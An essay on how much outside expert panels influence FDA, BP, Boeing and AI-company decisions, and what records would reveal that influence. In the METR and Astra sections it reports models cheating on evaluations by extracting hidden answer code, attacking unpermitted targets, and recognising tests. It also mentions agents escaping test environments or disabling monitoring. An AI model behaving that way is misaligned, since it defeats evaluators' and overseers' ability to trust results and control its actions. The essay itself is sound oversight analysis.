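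Officials' statements are stronger evidence. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency "would like to get away" from votes on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that he considered the meetings redundant and a tremendous amount of work. STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* cited three officials who said that new committee members now needed White House approval, whereas career staff used to handle appointments.

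At the same time, the FDA began holding meetings of what it called "expert panels". Agency officials told GAO that these panels were not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the source of many of the rules on openness and balance. In November 2025 the agency asked manufacturers to remove the most serious type of warning from hormone treatments for menopause. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that Commissioner Marty Makary said the change was "based on" one such panel. Daval and Kesselheim questioned whether using panels this way was lawful. Even if it was, the episode shows that an organisation can appear to take outside advice while dropping the safeguards that make such advice useful.

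### Committees that know more than the sponsor

Those warnings stemmed from a clinical trial that ended early, in 2002, on the advice of a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who watch a trial's results as they accumulate. The trial's sponsor, often a drug company, usually appoints and pays them. The arrangement looks weak by the standards of independence discussed earlier, but the committee sees the results and the sponsor does not, which is an advantage no panel at an AI company has had.

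In a typical large trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. A statistician outside the sponsor's trial team has the list of who is taking which and prepares a report for the committee. The sponsor's staff can attend the open session of the committee's meetings, which covers matters such as how fast the trial is recruiting patients. In the closed session, the members and the statistician compare deaths, side effects and benefits between the groups. Afterwards the committee usually tells the sponsor only whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

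Keeping early results secret protects the trial. A sponsor that saw them might stop the trial when they looked good by chance, or change what it measured if they looked poor. Patients and doctors might also drop out if they heard which treatment was doing better.

The committee agrees on a written charter with the sponsor before it first sees the results. The charter names the members, specifies who may see which figures, and sets the meeting schedule and conflict-of-interest rules, which normally exclude the trial's own investigators and people with a significant financial interest in the outcome. The charter or the trial's protocol also sets statistical rules for stopping the trial, because a committee that checks the results often enough will eventually see a striking difference by chance.

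If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual standard has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that it does. Testing the data at five evenly spaced points during a trial, each time at that standard, raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 14%. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common solution, keeps the overall chance at 5% by setting a very strict standard at first and relaxing it over time. With five tests, the difference between the groups must exceed 4.56 standard errors at the first test and 2.04 at the last, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

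The hormone trial was part of the Women's Health Initiative, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sponsored. It randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. Researchers hoped the hormones would prevent heart disease and feared they might cause breast cancer. They planned to follow the women for an average of eight and a half years.

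The trial's stopping rules required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The investigators had defined a "global index" in advance, which counted the first event each woman had from a list of serious events that included heart disease, breast cancer, stroke and hip fracture. This index gave the committee an agreed way to weigh a treatment that prevented some illnesses and caused others.

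In 2000 and 2001, after the committee saw early signs of harm to the heart and blood vessels, the investigators told the participants but continued the trial. On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, the committee recommended stopping because the figures for breast cancer had crossed the boundary for harm and the global index also pointed to more harm than benefit. The NIH agreed. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were eight more cases of invasive breast cancer than on placebo, eight more strokes, eight more blood clots in the lungs and seven more heart disease events, but six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures.

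The committee's influence is easier to see here than in the FDA's votes, because the sponsor had written down beforehand what it would do without the committee's advice. It planned to continue for about three more years but stopped within weeks. The investigators published the results that July.

The committee's recommendation left open how doctors should use the treatment. Even when a panel is right about the question it was given, other people can apply its answer too broadly. The women were 63 on average, and later analyses suggested a better balance of benefit and risk for those who start nearer to menopause. That was part of the argument for removing the warnings in 2025.

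Monitoring committees only advise sponsors. A companion trial tested oestrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy. By early 2004 its results had not crossed a stopping boundary, and the committee's members disagreed about whether to continue, but the NIH ended the trial. It is hard to say how often such committees change what a sponsor does, because most recommend continuing and their closed discussions rarely become public.

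### Two panels on industrial safety

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. That August, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, urged BP to commission an independent panel. The CSB asked BP to give the panel funding, authority and full access to data, records and employees. BP agreed and appointed eleven members under James Baker, a former secretary of state. They included a union official who monitored refinery safety, an MIT professor of engineering and a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

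Congress ordered the expert panel on Boeing in a law of December 2020, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) selected the members from categories set by the law, as panel members later told the Senate Commerce Committee. The table compares the two reviews, using the 2007 report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel and the Boeing panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

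| | BP panel | Boeing panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who required it | Nobody; a federal agency urged it | Congress |
| Who chose the members | BP | The FAA, within categories set by law |
| Period of work | October 2005 to January 2007 | March 2023 to February 2024 |
| Interviews | More than 700 | More than 250 |
| Documents | More than 340,000 pages | More than 4,000 pages |
| Surveys | Its own, with 7,451 replies from 10,298 workers | Seven by Boeing and two unions |
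| Outcome | Ten recommendations | 27 findings and 53 recommendations |
| Main recipient | BP's board | The FAA and Congress |

The panel that BP appointed saw far more than Boeing's, which was appointed from outside the company. BP paid for a staff and for technical consultants, who spent two weeks at each of four refineries and observed another auditor's work at the fifth. Boeing's panel signed non-disclosure agreements with the company and the FAA that prevented it from using assistants to go through the documents. BP probably had less to lose from openness by then, since it was already handing many of the same papers to people suing it over the explosion. The comparison suggests that appointing a panel from outside does little to improve its access unless the terms also provide for staff.

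The two panels' interviews also differed. At four of the refineries, the Baker panel's staff chose hourly workers to interview from lists that BP and the union had compiled together. No lawyer or company representative attended those interviews, and the staff promised not to tell BP what people said. BP's lawyers sat in on interviews with senior managers. At Boeing, some employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Several panel members thought that employees treated the review as an audit, and employees asked the experts few questions.

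BP still withheld legally privileged documents, certain emails and a few papers that it called sensitive, although it described the contents of some of these orally. The panel could not challenge the claims of privilege, but it listed the types of material it had not seen and said it did not doubt BP's good faith.

The Baker panel's main finding was that BP had mistaken a decline in injuries such as slips and falls for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The panel found serious weaknesses at all five of BP's US refineries. Under its terms, the panel could not assign blame, and it said it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs. The CSB, which was free to assign blame, concluded that organisational and safety deficiencies at every level of the corporation had caused the disaster.

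The Baker panel brought about its clearest change before it published anything. At BP's Whiting refinery in Indiana, the panel's consultants found pressure trapped between relief valves and rupture disks, thin plates that should burst when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Trapped pressure can stop a disk from bursting in time. Operators had logged the problem at seven of eight disks every quarter for two years. After the consultants raised it, BP quickly corrected the problem and alerted its other refineries. There is no sign in the record that BP was about to do so on its own.

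The panel that reviewed Boeing found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. It focused particularly on Boeing employees who certify parts of aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. The company had reorganised their unit to protect them, and the panel thought this had helped, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide furloughs. Koenig (2024) reported that these employees doubted whether they could raise problems safely. An AI company's safety staff are in a similar position, but have no legal duty to act for a regulator.

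BP could correct facts in the Baker report but had no control over its conclusions. The panel asked BP's board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years and to report publicly on progress. BP chose L. Duane Wilson, who had served on the panel. Even so, in October 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator proposed fining BP $87 million, largely because, it said, BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City as it had promised after the explosion. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP, killed 11 people. The panel had covered only refineries, but its warning about top management's oversight of major hazards could have applied to the rig as well.

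The FAA, Boeing's regulator, is responsible for following up on the panel's recommendations. In its September 2024 update, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the agency accepted all 53, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. It said it was tracking the completion of each one. Completing a recommendation is harder than accepting it and does not guarantee a safer aircraft.

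Neither case can show that a panel reduced accidents, because each concerns one company already under great pressure to change, and BP had announced many improvements before its panel reported. Delay is another limit. Congress ordered the Boeing review more than two years before the panel first met, and a section of fuselage blew off a Boeing 737 in flight seven weeks before the report came out.

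### What AI companies could copy

The largest difference between these fields and AI is the regulator. The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a drug, so a committee that persuades the agency affects the outcome even if the company disagrees. No American agency has to approve an AI model before its release. A panel at OpenAI or Anthropic therefore advises an organisation that would bear much of the cost of following its advice. A company could narrow the difference a little by sending the panel's advice to a government institute and to management at the same time. The institute could not block the release, but managers would know that it had also read the warning.

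Agreed measures of harm transfer only partly to AI. The hormone trial could count cancers and strokes because they were common enough to compare between two groups of women. The severe harms in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are ones everyone hopes will never happen, and the company can't compare a world where it released a model with one where it didn't. AI companies can, however, count near misses, such as agents that get out of a test environment or disable their monitoring. BP's experience shows that it matters which events a company counts. A fall in rude or incorrect chatbot answers could reassure an AI company much as the falling injury rate reassured BP, but it would be little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

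A panel overseeing an AI developer probably can't have a monitoring committee's greatest advantage, which is knowing the results before the sponsor does. A drug company can't unblind a trial without ruining it, whereas an AI developer can test its own model whenever it likes. Outside evaluators could still send their findings to the panel and the company at the same time, so that management had no time to decide how to present them.

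Rules fixed in advance are the easiest feature to copy. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the company runs the test five times and shows the panel only the best result, the chance that the panel sees a pass rises to 67%, assuming the runs are independent. A charter could prevent this by stating, before testing starts, which tests count, how many attempts the company gets and what score should delay a release.

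One objection to fixing a panel's rules in advance is that AI models change faster than drugs do. A charter written in January may not cover an ability that appears in June, so a company could follow it exactly and still release a model that everyone on the panel considered dangerous. Committees that monitor clinical trials face a milder version of this problem, and they treat their stopping rules as guidelines so that they can use judgement when something unexpected happens. An AI panel would need the same freedom to object to a model that had passed every agreed test. It would be reasonable to give the company less freedom, and to require a new round of testing before it releases a model that has failed a test.

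## What must be published for outsiders to judge a panel's influence

The FDA's advisory committees meet in public, so researchers could compare hundreds of their votes with what the agency later did. An AI company's panel normally meets in private, and the company may settle a question before anyone outside knows there was a decision to make. To judge such a panel's influence, outsiders need a published record of both what the panel advised and what the company did.

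### The record an outsider needs

| Entry in the record | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Members, their pay and their other ties to the company | To judge how free each member is to object |
| The panel's mandate and the exact question put to it | A panel that was asked whether a filter works has not approved a release |
| Material the members saw, and material they asked for but did not get | "No objection" means little if the members saw little |
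| Dates of the request, the advice and the decision | Advice that arrives after a decision cannot have changed it |
| Recommendations, votes and dissents | A 4–3 vote and a unanimous one call for different levels of confidence |
| The company's plan before it heard the advice | To tell a change from a coincidence |
| The company's answer and reasons | To see what it refused |
| What the company did later | To check that it kept its word |

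The published record for one release might read as follows. On 2 March the company planned to release a model to all customers on 1 May. On 9 March the panel asked for four sets of test results and received three. On 6 April it advised, by five votes to two, that only vetted laboratories should have access to the model's chemistry functions. The company agreed to this for three months and lifted the restriction on 1 August. This record would not help anyone misuse the model, but outsiders could see that the advice changed the launch, how long the change lasted, and that the panel did not receive all the test results it asked for.

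The company's prior plan is the hardest entry to get right. A company that writes down its plan after hearing the advice can describe its earlier intentions in whatever way suits it. To avoid this without revealing the plan early, the company can use a hash function, a calculation that turns any document into a short code. Before the panel meets, the company writes its plan, adds a long random number to the file, and publishes the file's code. Months later it publishes the file, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match. Changing a single comma would produce a different code, and the random number stops outsiders from working out the plan by testing likely wordings. A simpler method is to leave a sealed copy with an auditor.

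A company could still cheat by filing several plans and later revealing the most flattering one, so it should have to number its plans and publish all of them. It could also file a plan more reckless than its real one, so that the panel would appear to have persuaded it to be more careful. An auditor might catch this by comparing the filed plan with the launch documents staff were using the week it was filed.

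The record should also list the release decisions the company made without consulting the panel, so that outsiders would notice a decline in consultation like the one at the FDA.

### Why a high rate of agreement can mislead

Suppose Company A follows 18 of its panel's 20 recommendations. It could truthfully advertise that it follows its experts' advice 90% of the time. But 17 of the 20 matched what it already planned to do. The other three were contested, meaning the panel wanted something different from the plan, and the company followed only one of those. Company B follows only 12 of its panel's 20 recommendations, but 16 of the 20 were contested.

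| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Recommendations that matched the existing plan | 17 | 4 |
| Contested recommendations followed | 1 of 3 (33%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |

Company B has the lower rate of agreement, but its panel changed eight decisions and Company A's changed one.

The share of contested recommendations that a company follows is a better measure than the rate of agreement, but it also has weaknesses. Company A had only three contested recommendations. If they were a random sample of how it treats unwelcome advice, following one of the three would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Company B's panel may also have proposed many small changes that were easy to make. One postponed launch can matter more than eight reworded warnings, so an outsider needs to read the recommendations as well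 as count them.

The 17 recommendations that matched Company A's plan may have had some value too. The company may have written the plan with the panel's likely objections in mind. A panel's support can also protect a safeguard later, because a manager who wants to drop it has to explain why the company should abandon something its panel endorsed. The last entry in the record, on what the company did later, would help to show whether this happened.

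### What silence tells an outsider

If a company publishes none of this, outsiders may still learn something from its silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981, using the example of a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it to buyers.

Suppose each AI company has a score from 0 to 100 for how much its panel influences it, the scores are evenly spread, and any company can prove its score at no cost. If every company stays silent, outsiders will assume an average score of 50, so companies above 50 would do better to publish. Outsiders will then assume that the remaining silent companies average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would do better to publish too. This lowers the average for the silent companies to 12.5, and so on, until only a company with a score of 0 has no reason to publish. Outsiders would therefore be right to assume that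 any silent company has a score of 0.

This inference is weaker if publishing itself harms a company. If the harm is equivalent to losing 10 points, companies that score below 20 will stay silent, and their average score will be 10. The inference is also weaker if some companies have nothing to publish, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose that a quarter of companies never kept a record, that their panels are no better or worse than the others', and that outsiders cannot tell which companies they are. Any other company that scores below about 33 can then stay silent and be mistaken for one of them, and the average score of all the silent companies is also about 33.

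Readers may also be too trusting when information is withheld. In a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number, and the first player earned more when the guess was higher. Players with low numbers often said nothing, and their partners guessed too high.

It may be unclear what counts as good news about an expert panel. If a company reveals that its advisers stopped a launch, it shows that they have influence but also admits that it nearly released an unsafe model. Customers, investors and people suing the company may care more about the admission. Fortune reported that Zico Kolter declined in November 2025 to say whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had ever halted a release. Under the strict version of the argument, his silence implied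 that it never had. But he later described two delay requests in court, and if either came before that interview, his silence had concealed evidence of influence.

He gave confidentiality as his reason. If a committee decides before its first meeting to keep all its work confidential, outsiders can't learn anything about a particular case from its later silence. They can still ask why it adopted such a broad rule.

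A rule that lets a company publish only some of the results is more misleading. OpenAI's promise to report on the SSC's "adopted recommendations", quoted by Fortune (2024), was such a rule. A reader who sees five adopted recommendations cannot tell whether the committee made five or fifty. A company can avoid this by committing in advance to publish the same entries for every release, so that readers can see when one is missing.

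### DeepMind Health's reviewers and METR's independence note

DeepMind Health, the medical arm of the London AI company DeepMind, let its advisers publish their own reports. In 2016 it appointed a panel of unpaid public figures, chaired by the former member of Parliament Julian Huppert, to scrutinise its work with Britain's National Health Service. The reviewers could commission outside work and hired a firm to test the company's data security. In their first annual report, in July 2017, they criticised DeepMind's original agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust that had given it the records of about 1.6 million patients, for lacking clarity. In their second, in 2018, they raised concerns about DeepMind Health's business model and its relationship with Alphabet, which owned both DeepMind and Google. That November DeepMind announced that the team behind its hospital app would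 move to Google, and the panel ended.

These reports published the reviewers' criticisms in their own words, which is more than outsiders have had from any of OpenAI's advisory groups. They are less useful for measuring the reviewers' influence. When the reviewers criticised the Royal Free agreement, Britain's data protection regulator had been investigating it for about a year and had ruled against the hospital trust two days earlier. If DeepMind then wrote clearer agreements, either the reviewers or the regulator could have been the cause.

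METR worked under tighter terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post and explained in a footnote that both parties had informally understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

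The post includes findings that are awkward for OpenAI. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI let these findings through, but this is only weak evidence that its review was harmless, because METR said it could freely publish anything that rested only on information that was now public. That probably covers much of its testing of a released model.

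METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, a judgement that drew on incidents OpenAI had shared privately. If the same incidents had alarmed METR, OpenAI could have kept that conclusion out of METR's post. There is no sign that OpenAI removed anything, and METR presumably believed what it wrote. But if a post reached no conclusion about some risk, readers could not tell whether the evaluator had nothing to say or the company had blocked it.

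METR argued in the same footnote that developers can reasonably check reports for trade secrets, and that doing so lets them share more. A panel could accept the same check and attach a similar note to its advice, stating who had to approve the text and whether they had removed anything. This would take almost no effort. The redaction terms that METR later agreed with Anthropic go further, because Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

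### Who advised and who approved GPT-6 Astra

The launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, is a good test of what the company publishes when the stakes are high. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it considered the model's safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model with the *Safety overview* (2026), which lists seven main findings, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a much longer account of the tests and safeguards. *Path to Astra* and the *Safety overview* use "we" throughout and do not name anyone who advised on the launch or approved it.

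In the system card's only sentence on approval, OpenAI wrote that an internal Safeguards Report had informed the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the determination by "OpenAI leadership" that the safeguards were sufficient. This matches the procedure in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not say who in the leadership had decided or when, whether the SAG had attached conditions, or whether any of its members had disagreed. It withheld the full Safeguards Report because some details could help attackers.

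OpenAI did not mention the SSC in its account of the launch, although the committee can halt a release. The committee may have examined Astra closely, but the public cannot tell whether it did.

The card's mention of the Frontier Risk Council shows that OpenAI did form the council it had promised in December 2025, despite the near silence about it. OpenAI credited the council and some unnamed expert reviewers with feedback on four biological scenarios, which it was developing to prepare for future models that might reach the Critical level in biology. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, which it said had helped it define its threat models, choose evaluations and lengthen its list of possible safeguards. In the card, OpenAI does not credit the council with any advice on cybersecurity, although that was to be its first subject.

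Outside advice may have had a more direct effect on how OpenAI classified Astra in biology. OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the scores that would suggest a Critical capability on three new tests. One test measures how well a model predicts the effect of mutations on a human protein. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI called the threshold preliminary and said it was hard to set, but it did not publish the median or range of the experts' answers, though neither would help anyone make a weapon. Readers therefore can't tell whether most of the experts suggested a score like 0.80, which would make OpenAI stricter than its advisers, or one like 0.40, which would mean Astra had reached the level they thought worrying.

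OpenAI disclosed far more about outside evaluators. It named the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan, and published some of their doubts. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning at high volume for two of them. Apollo believed the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra when it acted as an agent.

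The table applies the record to what OpenAI disclosed in the system card.

| Entry | Outside advisers | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Names | The council as a body, but no individuals | Five organisations; four red-teaming firms unnamed |
| Pay and conflicts | Not given | Not given |
| Question | Future biological risks; scores for biology tests | Usually clear |
| Material seen | Some biological scenarios | Often described |
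| Dates | Not given | Length of testing given for Apollo |
| Advice and dissents | General topics only | Summaries of findings, with some limitations |
| OpenAI's prior plan | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI's answer | A general statement that the advice helped | Rarely tied to a particular finding |

The four unnamed firms tried to bypass Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI described its relationships with the firms as longstanding. Their experience working with OpenAI may make their tests better, but outsiders cannot check how much other business they do with the company.

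The missing answers matter most where an outsider found a serious problem. In AISI's simulated security exercises, Astra attacked targets it had no permission to attack in 60 of 499 runs whose instructions did not mention internet access. OpenAI published this result but did not say in the card whether it had changed any safeguard because of it. AISI had doubts about the result, since Astra may have attacked only because it realised the targets were simulated. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI acted on the finding, had already dealt with the problem, or judged the evidence too weak.

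The card has a dated log of changes. On 9 September OpenAI added a clarification that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. OpenAI did not say what prompted the addition. A panel's record could include a similar log that also gives the source of each change.

### What the laws and the White House Accord require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering a panel's influence. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must describe in their safety frameworks whether and how outside input affects their decisions to develop and release models. In a report on each model, they must also tell the EU's AI Office how they decided to go ahead and whether outside input informed the decision.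 This wording covers advice from an expert panel. The code separately requires tests by independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search.

OpenAI signed the code, so if it offers Astra in the EU, the AI Office should have an unpublished account of the outside input. The code only requires companies to publish summaries of these reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

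California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Each model report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A panel that carried out such an assessment might count as a third party, but the law does not require developers to disclose who advised on the release or what they did with the advice. OpenAI's account of outside evaluators in the Astra system card is the kind of information the law requires, which may help explain why it is much fuller than the account of advisers.

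SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. This could make voluntary disclosures about a panel more believable. In Grossman and Milgrom's argument, silence is a bad sign only if companies can prove their good news, and a legal penalty for lying partly substitutes for that proof.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same gap because lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. As introduced in 2025, a separate California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and that certified developers gain a defence against some lawsuits. The certifiers' job would be closer to an auditor's than to an adviser's.

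On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or choose a testing method.

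The Accord's four commitments, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), do not mention advisory panels or require anyone to publish an auditor's report. They may still lead to some public reports. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire provide for such reports, and OpenAI said in November that the agreements supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro.

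| Rule | Outside evaluators or auditors | Outside expert panels | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Required, with exceptions | Covered, as outside input to a decision | Summaries, where necessary |
| SB 53 (California) | Must disclose how far they were involved | Covered only if they assess risks | A framework, and a report on each new model |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California |
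| White House Accord (voluntary) | Promised | Not covered | No promise to publish |

An American company could therefore have no panel, or ignore its panel's warnings and never disclose them, and still comply with all the American rules in the table.

### Candour, security and delay

The best argument against publishing a panel's work is that people speak less freely when they know others will read their words. The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence on this. In 1993 the members of its interest-rate committee learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement in meetings. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) analysed the language of the transcripts and found that less experienced members seemed to prepare more thoroughly but also to conform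 more. They concluded that, on balance, these members' contributions had become more informative.

Candour is therefore a concern, even when publication is five years away. But it is mainly a reason to keep transcripts private, and the record described earlier does not need them. Panel members could argue in private and then publish a short opinion with a count of the votes, and anyone who disagreed could write a dissent. Managers could still raise a bad idea in conversation without having it published, because the record would contain only the plan they had formally filed.

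Security is a good reason to withhold certain details, but often only temporarily. In its tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI withheld the products' names while their makers worked on fixes. Once most users have installed the fixes, the names are much less sensitive. A workable route to a biological weapon remains dangerous, so a company should be able to withhold the biological scenarios permanently, but still publish how many recommendations the panel made about them and how many the company followed.

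A company could publish the record in two stages. Within two weeks of a release, it could name the panel's members and publish their interests, the question they answered, the dates, how many recommendations it followed and refused, and whether anyone dissented. Within a year, it could publish the recommendations themselves, its original plan and its reasons, leaving out anything that would still help an attacker. For these omissions, it could follow SB 53's rule, which requires a developer that redacts a published document to say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security and secrecy allow, and to keep the full version for five years. A government institute could then compare the two versions.

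Publishing even bare numbers has drawbacks. If a company discloses that it refused two recommendations, reporters will try to find out what they were, and attackers may guess that the model has a weakness. Managers who dislike the attention may also consult the panel less often, which is another reason to list the decisions it never saw. It may sometimes be right for a company to wait longer than two weeks to publish, for example while it repairs a fault that the panel found. An auditor could confirm that the reason for the delay was genuine and set a date for the delay to end.

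AI companies replace their models so quickly that a record published after a year will usually concern a model that few people still use. The record would come too late to affect that model's release, but it would still help outsiders judge the panel's influence, because a company's treatment of unwelcome advice probably changes more slowly than its models do. Ten such records would give outsiders a reasonable basis for predicting how the company would respond to the next warning.

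If a panel believes that a release planned for next week could kill many people, its members would need to be able to alert a government institute immediately and in confidence, rather than rely on delayed publication. The record could later show that they had done so.
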